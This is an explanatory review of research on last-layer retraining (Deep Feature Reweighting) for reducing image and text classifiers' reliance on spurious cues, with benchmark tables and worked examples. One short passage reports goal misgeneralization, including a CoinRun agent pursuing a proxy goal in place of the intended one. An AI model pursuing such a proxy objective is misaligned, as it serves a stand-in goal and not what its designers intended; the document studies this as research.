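# Does Retraining Only the Last Layer Reduce a Model's Reliance on Spurious Cues?

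## Spurious cues, features and the last layer

Neural networks that classify images or text sometimes learn shortcuts from their labelled examples. Suppose a network has to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Ducks and gulls mostly appear on water, so a network that detects only lakes and beaches will classify most of the photographs correctly, but it will probably label a duck in a wood as a landbird.

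Researchers call the background in this example a spurious cue, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task. The bird is the core feature, which is tied to what the designers want the model to predict. Spurious cues also occur in medical imaging, where mistakes are more serious. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions pneumonia detectors that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses a set of X-rays in which most patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, so a network can detect the treatment instead of the disease.

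Kirichenko and colleagues proposed Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which keeps every layer of a trained network except the last and fits a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label. This takes much less compute than retraining the whole network on better data. The question is when it is enough to end the model's reliance on the cue. The same question arises for game-playing agents and language models, which can learn a stand-in for the intended objective much as a bird classifier can learn to rely on the background.

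### Features and the weights on them

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, split a network into two parts. In slightly simplified notation:

f(x) = w · g(x)

Here x is the input, such as a photograph. The feature extractor g is all the layers before the last, and it turns x into a list of numbers called features. The last layer, or head, has a list of weights w. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, w₁g₁(x) + w₂g₂(x) + …, usually plus a constant. With two classes, the sign of the sum determines which class the model predicts. With more than two, each class has its own list of weights, and the model predicts the class with the highest sum.

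A made-up network with only two features shows why it matters to distinguish the features from the last layer. The first feature, g₁, is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second, g₂, is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. With last-layer weights (1, 2), a waterbird on water scores 1 + 2 = 3, which is correct, but a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network labels it a landbird. With weights (2, 1), the same photograph of a waterbird on land scores 2 − 1 = 1, which is correct, even though the features have not changed. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that real networks often learn the bird as well as the background, and fail because the last layer puts too much weight on the background.

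So a network can contain a feature without using it. With weights (0, 2), the bird is still present in g₁ but has no influence on the output. Information is decodable if a simple linear model, called a probe, can read it off the features. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against treating a successful probe as evidence of use, since later computation may never draw on the information. Evidence of use requires an intervention, such as removing the information from the features and measuring whether the output changes. Even then, an unchanged output does not prove that the information was unused, because the network may also hold it elsewhere. A new last layer may therefore still be able to use a core feature that a biased model ignores, or a spurious cue that a repaired model ignores.

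### Standard training and the worst group

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the network with the lowest average error over the n training examples:

minimize (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the correct label of example i and ℓ measures the error on that example. The averaging is what lets the cue in. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing birds from one photograph collection on backgrounds from another, in such proportions that the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. A rule that reads only the background is therefore right 95% of the time in training, and wrong on every exception.

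To make the exceptions visible, researchers divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and cue. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. (These sizes are matched to groups as in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), because Kirichenko and colleagues print the same sizes in an order that does not match their list of groups.) Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest.

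Average accuracy can hide failures on a small group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, and the usual average for this dataset weights each group by its share of the training data, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose little more than one percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues found that standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on new photographs but only 60.0% on the worst group. The same model had scored 100% in every group on the training photographs, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

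### The four usual tests

Much of the evidence on last-layer retraining comes from the same four datasets.

| Dataset | Label to predict | Spurious cue | Rarest group in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 56 waterbirds on land, out of 4,795 images |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not, in photographs of celebrities | Gender | 1,387 blond men, out of 162,770 images |
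| MultiNLI | Whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither | A negation word such as "never" in the second sentence | 1,521 entailments with a negation word, out of 206,175 pairs |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Mention of a demographic identity | 12,731 toxic comments that name no identity, out of 269,038 comments |

The cues differ a lot in strength. In CelebA, 94% of the blond people are women. In MultiNLI, by Hill and colleagues' counts, 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, against 30% of the pairs without one. The CivilComments cue is far weaker. About 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, against about 8% of the rest, so no model could score well there from the cue alone.

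It is also debatable whether all of these cues are spurious. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that a model might need negation words to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This seems right, since a model that ignored the word "never" would misinterpret sentences containing it.

CivilComments scores can't always be compared directly, because papers use two versions of the dataset. Izmailov and colleagues and Hill and colleagues merge eight identity categories into a single cue, which gives four groups, while Kirichenko and colleagues keep the categories separate and report the score for the worst of 16 overlapping groups. Scores for rare groups are also less reliable because these groups are small in the test data too. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes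 the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point.

### Probing, fine-tuning and proxy goals

The networks in these tests are usually pretrained. For images, researchers mostly use ResNet-50, pretrained to classify the large ImageNet photograph collection. For text, they use BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. There are two common ways to adapt such a model. Full fine-tuning continues to train every layer on the new task, while linear probing keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only a linear layer on top. In the benchmark papers, "standard training" usually means full fine-tuning to minimize the average error.

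Last-layer retraining, like linear probing, fits w while g stays fixed. But its features come from a network already trained on the biased task, and it fits the new layer to held-out examples, called the retraining set.

Two more terms describe the same problem in systems that act. A proxy goal is an objective that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as a system competently pursuing such a goal in new conditions even though its training signal was correct. In a well-known example, an agent in the video game CoinRun heads for the end of the level, where the coin was during training, instead of for the coin. The definition is based on behaviour and does not require the network to contain any representation of a goal. Reweighting an agent's features may therefore fail to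 repair it, since there may be no feature for "the goal" to reweight.

### Repair and prevention

Two claims about frozen features are easily confused. The first is that if a model already relies on a cue, fitting a new last layer on data that break the link between cue and label will reduce that reliance. The second is that a model will not come to rely on the cue if its pretrained features stay frozen from the start and only the last layer is trained on the task.

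The case that retraining the last layer reduces reliance on spurious cues rests on DFR and its successors, but researchers disagree about how complete the reduction is. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

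Support for the idea that training only the last layer could prevent reliance on spurious cues comes from Kumar and colleagues. They found that linear probing, which trains only the last layer, beat full fine-tuning on unfamiliar data when the pretrained features were good and the change in the data was large. However, their tests mostly concern inputs that look different from the training data, such as sketches in place of photographs, rather than cues that stop predicting the label.

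Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, froze CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, and fitted a linear layer on the ordinary Waterbirds training set. Accuracy was 93.5% on average and 7.9% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.7% and 11.9%. They also tested CLIP without training it on the task, choosing the class whose name, in a phrase like "photo of a waterbird", lay closest to the image in CLIP's feature space. Accuracy was then 36.6% on the worst Waterbirds group and 74.0% on the worst CelebA group. Training the last layer on biased data thus greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group, although the features did not change.

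This follows from the formula, because freezing the earlier layers fixes g but training still sets w. If g contains the background and using it improves predictions on the training data, w will give it weight.

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) in effect reversed the repair in *BiasFlow*. They started with a network that scored 86.3% on the worst group of CelebA after training with group DRO, a method that minimizes the error on the worst group instead of the average error. When they froze its features and fitted a new last layer on the ordinary, biased training data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as the 40.0% they report for standard training. This is a small experiment on one dataset, but as in the CLIP result, the original model's robustness did not carry over to a new last layer fitted on its features.

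If a badly chosen last layer can do so much damage on good features, that is some reason to expect a well-chosen one to help. But freezing the features doesn't by itself prevent reliance on spurious cues, and anyone who fits another layer on a repaired model's features may need to take the same care again.

### What a repair needs

DFR is based on the hypothesis, stated in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), that models that rely on a spurious cue have still learned the core features, and fail because the last layer gives the cue too much weight. A new last layer can fix this only if five conditions hold.

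1. The core feature is in the frozen features. If g carries no information about the bird, no choice of w can bring it back.

2. A linear layer can separate the core feature from the cue. This asks for more than presence. Suppose the made-up network above had a single feature equal to the bird value plus twice the background value. Waterbirds would then score 3 on water and −1 on land, and landbirds would score 1 on water and −3 on land. Each of the four cases has its own number, so the information about the bird is all there. But the two kinds of bird alternate along the line, and no single cut-off puts the waterbirds on one side.

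3. The retraining data tell the two apart. If every waterbird in the retraining set is on water and every landbird on land, a head that reads the background fits as well as one that reads the bird. Hill and colleagues found that last-layer retraining improved clearly on standard training only when the groups were better balanced in the retraining set than in the original training set.

4. The fitting procedure makes use of that information. Holstege and colleagues show that common ways of fitting a linear layer favour features that vary a lot, because these procedures prefer small weights. Say the background feature ran from −5 to +5 while the bird feature ran from −1 to +1. To shift the output by 1, the head would need a weight of 1 on the bird but only 0.2 on the background, and a penalty on squared weights would charge 1 for the bird and 0.04 for the background. The head can then lean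 on the background even where the data contain enough exceptions to show that the bird is the better guide.

5. The unwanted preference sits in the last layer. For a classifier this adds little to the other conditions, since its output is nothing more than w · g(x). It matters more for systems that act over many steps or write text word by word. There the earlier layers may already have fixed the course of action, with the last layer only translating it into a button press or a word, and new weights at the end would leave that earlier computation as it was.

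## How last-layer retraining works and what it achieved

On standard benchmarks, Kirichenko and colleagues found that Deep Feature Reweighting raised worst-group accuracy about as much as methods that retrain the whole network. In later work with less data, the gains were smaller and less consistent.

### The procedure

For Waterbirds the steps are:

1. Train every layer on the full training set with standard training, making no attempt to balance the groups.
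2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest. Run the validation images through the frozen layers and save the features, which for a ResNet-50 means 2,048 numbers per image.
3. Build a group-balanced retraining set from the validation images, which played no part in training the features. Keep every image in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups. This leaves about 500 images.
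4. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the retraining set. Then fit a new last layer from scratch, using logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit for ten random subsets, and average the ten sets of weights.

With labels y = ±1 and m images in the retraining set, the logistic regression looks for the weights that

minimize (1/m) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w · g(xᵢ))) + λ Σ |wⱼ|

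The first sum runs over the images and is small when the scores have the same signs as the labels. The second sum, the L1 penalty, runs over the features and grows with the absolute size of each weight, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Kirichenko and colleagues added it because there are about four times as many features as images, and they wanted the new layer to drop irrelevant features.

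The strength of the penalty, λ, is the only setting to tune. To choose it, the researchers fitted the layer on half of the validation data with each of seven values, kept the value with the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted the layer on all the validation data.

The penalty and the averaging both help, but most of the gain remains without them. Standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% on Waterbirds and 46.9% on CelebA. Last-layer retraining raised these to 87.7% and 86.0% without the penalty, and to 92.9% and 88.3% with it. On CelebA, retraining on a single balanced subset gave about 85%, and averaging over three gave 88.6%.

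Competing methods also use validation data with group labels, though usually only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such data should also use it to fit the model. This takes little compute. Once they had saved the features, they could fit a last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single graphics processor.

### A worked example with two features

A made-up case shows why different data lead to different weights. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature is c = y + noise, where the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.5. The cue s equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise, so the correlation between cue and label is ρ = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

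Least squares can stand in for logistic regression here, because it has an exact solution. It chooses the weights that minimize the average of (w_c c + w_s s − y)². Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

1.5 w_c + ρ w_s = 1

ρ w_c + w_s = ρ

The 1.5 is the average of c², with 1 coming from the label and 0.5 from the noise. The solution is

w_c = (1 − ρ²) / (1.5 − ρ²) = 0.19 / 0.69 ≈ 0.275

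w_s = 0.5ρ / (1.5 − ρ²) = 0.45 / 0.69 ≈ 0.652

The cue gets more than twice the weight of the core feature. For an example with y = +1 and a misleading cue, s = −1, the score is 0.275c − 0.652, which is positive only if c is above about 2.37. But c averages 1 in such cases, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the model is right only about 2.6% of the time. When the cue agrees with the label, the model is almost always right, which brings its overall accuracy to about 95%.

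If the retraining set is balanced, the cue agrees with the label half the time, so ρ = 0 and the same formulas give w_s = 0 and w_c = 1/1.5 ≈ 0.667. The model then predicts from the sign of c alone and is right about 92% of the time, whether or not the cue agrees with the label.

Retraining the last layer raises accuracy on the misleading cases from 2.6% to 92%, but it lowers overall accuracy on data like the original training set from 95% to 92%. Every choice of last layer involves this trade-off, because a cue that predicts the correct label 95% of the time helps on average.

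The 0.5 in the numerator of w_s is the variance of the noise in the core feature. The model relies on the cue because of this noise. Without it, the cue would get no weight, even with ρ = 0.9. The example also favors the method, since it provides the core feature and the cue as separate numbers and assumes unlimited data.

### Results on the four benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with standard training and with group DRO, which trains every layer. All figures are percentages.

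| Dataset | Worst group, standard | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, group DRO | Mean, standard | Mean, DFR | Mean, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 88.9 |

Retraining the last layer raises worst-group accuracy by between 8.8 points (on MultiNLI) and 41.4 points (on CelebA). On MultiNLI, the worst group ends up only about seven points below the mean, so the general difficulty of the task probably explains much of the remaining error. On CivilComments, the worst group is still 17 points below the mean.

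Mean accuracy fell on every dataset, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. This is the trade-off from the worked example. Mean accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data, where the cue is usually right, so a model that stops using the cue gets some examples wrong that the cue would have gotten right.

On three of the datasets, DFR beat group DRO or came within about a point of it, and on MultiNLI it trailed by three points. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, while DFR requires group labels only for the validation data. That saves a lot of labelling, although the validation set can be large. MultiNLI's has 82,462 sentence pairs, and a balanced subset uses only 3,678 of them because the rarest group has 613.

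Spread Spurious Attribute is a fairer comparison because it uses the same labels as DFR. It predicts group labels for the training data from those in the validation data, then trains the whole network. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA, 76.6% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments, so each method was ahead on two datasets. DFR's main advantage is that it is simpler and needs less compute.

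The results also depend little on how biased the original network is. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds with eight combinations of settings, and worst-group accuracy after standard training ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%. After DFR it ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%, and the network that started at 24.1% reached 88.0%. Low worst-group accuracy after standard training is therefore a poor predictor of whether retraining the last layer can help.

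### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested DFR on networks trained on ImageNet, which tend to rely on backgrounds and textures although nobody planted those cues.

To test reliance on backgrounds, they froze an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and fitted last layers that sort images into nine broad classes. A layer fitted on 45,000 ordinary photographs correctly classified 92% of objects shown against black, but only 86% of objects shown against randomly chosen backgrounds. The features were evidently good enough to recognize most objects without context, and the wrong background lowered accuracy.

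Last layers retrained on images with random backgrounds did clearly better on both of these tests, and on objects placed in front of paintings. When half of the retraining images were ordinary photographs, accuracy on ordinary photographs barely fell. Accuracy improved only slightly on ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The researchers think this is because its images differ from photographs in much more than the background.

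The texture experiment shows more clearly how much a new last layer can achieve. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2018 that ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, as in an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is the share of such images that a model classifies by shape. To raise it, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on a stylized version of ImageNet, in which a style-transfer program had removed the original textures. Kirichenko and colleagues used the same stylized images but trained only a new last layer.

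| Layers trained | Training images | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| All | Stylized | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| All | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Last layer only, on the ordinary network | Stylized | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Last layer only, on the ordinary network | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% |

On stylized images alone, retraining the last layer raised shape bias by 12.6 points, while training every layer from scratch raised it by 60. Both versions had the same kind of training data, so the difference probably comes from the features. A network trained on ordinary photographs has learned something about shape, but much less than one trained from the start on images where texture was useless. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that full retraining is still better for getting the highest possible shape bias.

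With ordinary and stylized images together, the gap almost closed, at 30.6% against 34.7%, but neither network had changed much. Combining the two sets also improved robustness slightly, raising accuracy from 23.8% to 27.2% on ImageNet-R and from 39.8% to 40.7% on a set of artificially corrupted photographs.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a last layer can favour texture even when good shape features are available. They base this on a network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones. It did better than the standard network on several tests, which suggests that it had learned better shape features, but its shape bias was only 20.5%.

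### Forerunners and a parallel result

Others had refitted a last layer before Kirichenko and colleagues. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019), Kang, Xie and colleagues did so for datasets in which a few classes have most of the examples. They reused the original training data but drew equally from each class. This corrects for rare classes but leaves the link between cue and label in place. With equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, 95% of the waterbirds would still be on water. Menon, Rawat and Kumar came closer to DFR in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* (2020) by refitting the classifier to correct poor accuracy on subgroups. They also reused training data, and Kirichenko and colleagues got better results with held-out data.

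*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) is independent work on a parallel problem, domain generalization. A model learns from several kinds of data, such as photographs and paintings, and must then do well on a kind that was absent from training. Networks often fail at this, and the paper investigates whether the features or the last layer causes the failure.

They trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way on the available domains and froze its features. They then fitted a last layer using examples from the test domain as well, which the task forbids, and measured accuracy on separate examples. They called this "cheating" and compared it with training every layer of a network on the same data.

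The new last layer beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to the fully trained network and sometimes did better, although it was about five points behind on a few domains. The researchers also fitted the same kind of layer on features from the pretrained network, before any training on the task. This did not reliably work, so the good result depended on features learned from training on a related task, not just on having a very large number of features to choose from.

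Rosenfeld and colleagues also designed DARE, a method for training the last layer without data from the test domain, which may be unavailable in real applications. DARE first transforms the features of each training domain so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then fits one linear layer on all the domains, constrained so that each domain's average features give every class the same probability. For a new domain, it uses the average of the training domains' transformations. DARE did as well as earlier methods or better.

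The two studies share no datasets, which makes their agreement more convincing. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues measured accuracy in a new domain, which can improve even if the model still relies on a given spurious cue.

### Comparisons since 2023

These results date from 2022 and 2023, and DFR has held up fairly well as a benchmark method since then. Kirichenko and colleagues cite *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compared many robustness methods on datasets whose spurious attributes were unknown during training and found that DFR performed best on average.

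DFR can lower average accuracy much more outside the four standard datasets. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, tested it on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The task was to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, with the patient's race and gender as the spurious attributes. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 22.0% to 72.7%, but average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 78.7%, so the overall error rate more than doubled. The other methods in the comparison also lowered average accuracy. Ye and colleagues' own method did best, with 73.6% on the worst group and 79.9% on average. Like DFR, it trains only a last layer on frozen features, but it does not need group labels.

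Published DFR scores also vary between papers. Ye and colleagues list worst-group scores of 70.8% on MultiNLI and 81.8% on CivilComments, compared with 74.7% and 70.1% in the original paper. The two versions of CivilComments could explain part of the gap on that dataset, since the worst of 16 groups tends to score lower than the worst of four.

Some newer methods include DFR as a component. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the training images into two halves by how well each image's features match its label. They then train the network to do about equally well on both. Finally, they fit a group-balanced last layer on several saved versions of the network and keep the best combination.

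Across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, ProME's worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0%, against 83.8% for DFR. Almost all of this lead comes from CivilComments, where ProME scored 78.7% and DFR 70.1%. On Waterbirds, they scored 93.1% and 92.9%. Wang and colleagues took DFR's scores from its original paper instead of running the method under the same conditions, so the comparison is only rough.

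In controlled experiments, they trained features for Waterbirds in four different ways, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2%. After they fitted new last layers, it ranged from 90.3% to 91.6%. On CivilComments, the spread shrank from 10 points to 0.3. The new last layer removed nearly all the differences between these ways of training the features, though the variants all come from one family of methods. This makes it doubtful that ProME's way of dividing the images explains its lead on CivilComments.

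### A test with very little data

Delzer and Bender (2026) report the least favourable results in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They argue that DFR and group DRO had already been shown to work when hundreds of exceptions to the cue are available, and chose to test them with very few. Four of their five tasks had 800 training images, with only eight in each of the rarest groups. The validation sets had two images for each of these groups, which gave little basis for choosing settings. The networks were ResNet-18s with no pretraining.

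Delzer and Bender made two versions of each of these four tasks. In the first, the cue matched the label for 98% of the images in both classes. In the second, the cue was almost constant within one class and split evenly in the other. For the fifth task, they used a medical dataset of 1,507 images without changing it.

One of the rival methods, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), generates altered images that change the biased model's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but in these experiments it was a model trained on balanced data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

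| Task and cue | Classes with a biased cue | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of the background | Both | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Same | One | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 78.0 |
| Smiling or not; a faint or bold watermark | Both | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| Same | One | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 84.4 |
| Blond or not; gender | Both | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
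| Same | One | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 67.9 |
| Cancer in tissue or not; colours typical of a hospital | Both | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Same | One | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 36.2 |
| Growth stage of an ovarian follicle; its size | Both, naturally | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

DFR helped substantially in five of the nine cases and made little difference in the other four. Group DRO, which could change every layer, did better in seven. DFR had the best score only on the follicles, where the retraining set had 372 images instead of 32. But the test set for that task has only about 150 images, so the small differences there between the repaired models mean little.

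Delzer and Bender modified the method Kirichenko and colleagues proposed. They took DFR's retraining images from the training set to give every method the same data, and they point out that this probably weakened DFR. They also used no penalty on the weights. Most of the networks already classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, so a new layer could fit those images without relying much less on the cue.

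Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that this handicap can be large. When they fitted the last layer on the same frozen features for Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with balanced training data and 92.5% with balanced validation data. The smallest Waterbirds training group has 56 images, seven times as many as the smallest group in most of Delzer and Bender's tasks. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 images, the difference was less than two points.

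Delzer and Bender also tried the methods without known group labels. As groups, they used clusters from a program that sorts images by which parts influenced the model's answer. The program produced no usable labels for four of the nine cases. On the follicles, DFR raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 72.5% to 76.1% with these labels and to 82.7% with the true ones.

The comparison with CFKD is the most informative part of the study because CFKD also retrained only the last layer in these experiments. In the first row of the table, both methods started from the same network and the same frozen features, but DFR reached 4.8% and CFKD 88.3%. CFKD had the help of an image generator and a teacher trained on balanced data, and it made the worst group worse in one of the cancer tasks. Even so, its score on the squares shows that the biased network's features contained the brightness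 of the square in a form that a linear layer could use, but DFR did not have the right data to find it.

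## What the frozen features contain

The experiment with the squares showed that even a badly biased network can hold a usable core feature. Last-layer retraining relies on such features, and biased networks often have them on the usual image benchmarks. Under other conditions, training can leave the core feature weak, or mix it with the spurious cue so that reweighting only partly separates them.

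### Waterbirds without the backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether biased networks had learned anything about the birds by replacing the backgrounds of test images with plain grey. They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50s on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on both the original and the grey-background images without changing any weights in between. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

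| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% (the standard version) | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. On ordinary images, it misclassified most of the worst group. When the backgrounds were removed, it came within 1.5 points of a network trained only on birds against a grey background.

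The networks' scores suggest how this is possible. The score for an ordinary image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird on grey and for the background alone, so a misleading background can outweigh the bird while the bird's contribution stays intact. The result also held when the task was to classify the background and the bird was the cue. In that case, a network trained without exceptions reached 36.1% accuracy on the worst group and 92.7% on backgrounds alone.

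However, these networks had already learned a lot from ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, standard training on Waterbirds gave 6.9% accuracy on the worst group, and retraining the last layer raised this only to 53.9%. On CelebA, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%, not far below the result with pretraining. They attribute the difference to Waterbirds being much smaller. So the grey-background test mainly shows that biased fine-tuning did not destroy a feature learned largely in pretraining.

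### Dominoes

The Dominoes datasets allow a test without pretraining. Each image stacks two smaller ones, like the halves of a domino. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to recognize and is the cue. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to recognize. Depending on the version, it shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. Harshay Shah and colleagues used such images in 2020 to show that networks can rely entirely on the simpler of two features.

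Kirichenko and colleagues trained small ResNets on these images from random weights, with the digit matching the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training set. At 100%, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three versions. The researchers then fitted a linear layer to the features, using balanced held-out images, to see whether it could decode the bottom half.

When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the new layer did almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. At 100%, it still did well on the 7s and 9s and on the clothes, although the original networks had misclassified every image in the worst group. It did poorly on the cars and trucks, where the core feature is much harder than the cue.

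A further control weakens part of this result. Almost any features learned from images might help to tell a coat from a dress, so the researchers trained networks on the top digits alone and then fitted new last layers for the bottom halves. These reached 92.5% on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. Networks trained on whole images with a perfect cue did better than this only on the 7s and 9s, at about 99%. When the training data included exceptions to the cue, whole-image training beat the control on all three versions.

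Networks can therefore learn a core feature from a small share of training examples where the spurious cue doesn't match the label. Without such examples, a decodable core feature may just be a by-product of learning to detect something else.

A similar test with coloured digits shows a more gradual loss. Kirichenko and colleagues divided the ten digits into five classes and gave each class a colour. When colour and class were uncorrelated, a small network scored 94.5% on its worst group. With a 95% correlation it scored 40.8%, and retraining the last layer raised this to 91.6%. At 99.5% and 100%, the networks scored zero before retraining and 80.4% and 77.3% after it. Much of the core feature survived at these levels, but retraining recovered less of the lost accuracy.

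### Pretraining and architecture

Izmailov and colleagues tested whether robust training methods produce better features than standard training by retraining the last layer of every network and comparing the results on six datasets. After retraining, the robust methods they tried led standard training by at most one or two points on every dataset. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining raised the worst-group score of standard training from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the score of group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%.

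Retraining the last layer also did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite images, where the retraining data came from the same later years as the test data. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mostly by finding better weights for the last layer. This agrees with an earlier experiment by Deng and colleagues, in which a group DRO network lost its robustness when they replaced its last layer with one fitted on biased data.

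The choice of network and pretraining mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of two other image datasets. On three of the four datasets, networks with higher average accuracy after standard training also had higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining, and the relationship was nearly linear. On the fourth, a set of chest X-rays with drains, retraining the last layer seldom helped.

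ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, both about four points higher than DFR with a ResNet-50. Convolutional networks and vision transformers, the other main type of image model, showed no clear difference.

On Waterbirds, some networks hardly needed the training images. Without training on them, a ResNet-50 reached 88.2% with a new last layer, and a ConvNeXt reached 94.0%, compared with 94.3% after training on Waterbirds. The larger ImageNet includes many of the same bird species, so Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. Their advice seems right, although much of the literature still depends on the dataset. On the other three image datasets, training on the task improved every network's features.

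A network's accuracy before last-layer retraining can be a misleading guide to its accuracy afterwards. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards. Weight decay had reduced the last layer's reliance on the cue without improving the features. Anyone who plans to retrain the last layer can avoid this problem by comparing networks after retraining.

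### Features that training suppresses

Some synthetic experiments are less encouraging. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, created images of shapes with different colours and textures. Even in an untrained network, a linear layer could decode the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer, and the shape and texture better than chance. Training the network to classify one of these properties made that property easier to decode and the others harder.

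Training also removed some information about properties that would have helped predict the label. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from the trained network's features, but shape was less decodable than before training in two of the three layers examined.

In their second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen made the less reliable feature easier to compute. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. One half of the list contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract. The other half contained a hard feature that required combining several values nonlinearly and matched the label 90% of the time. They trained five-layer networks on 256 examples and varied how often the easy feature matched the label.

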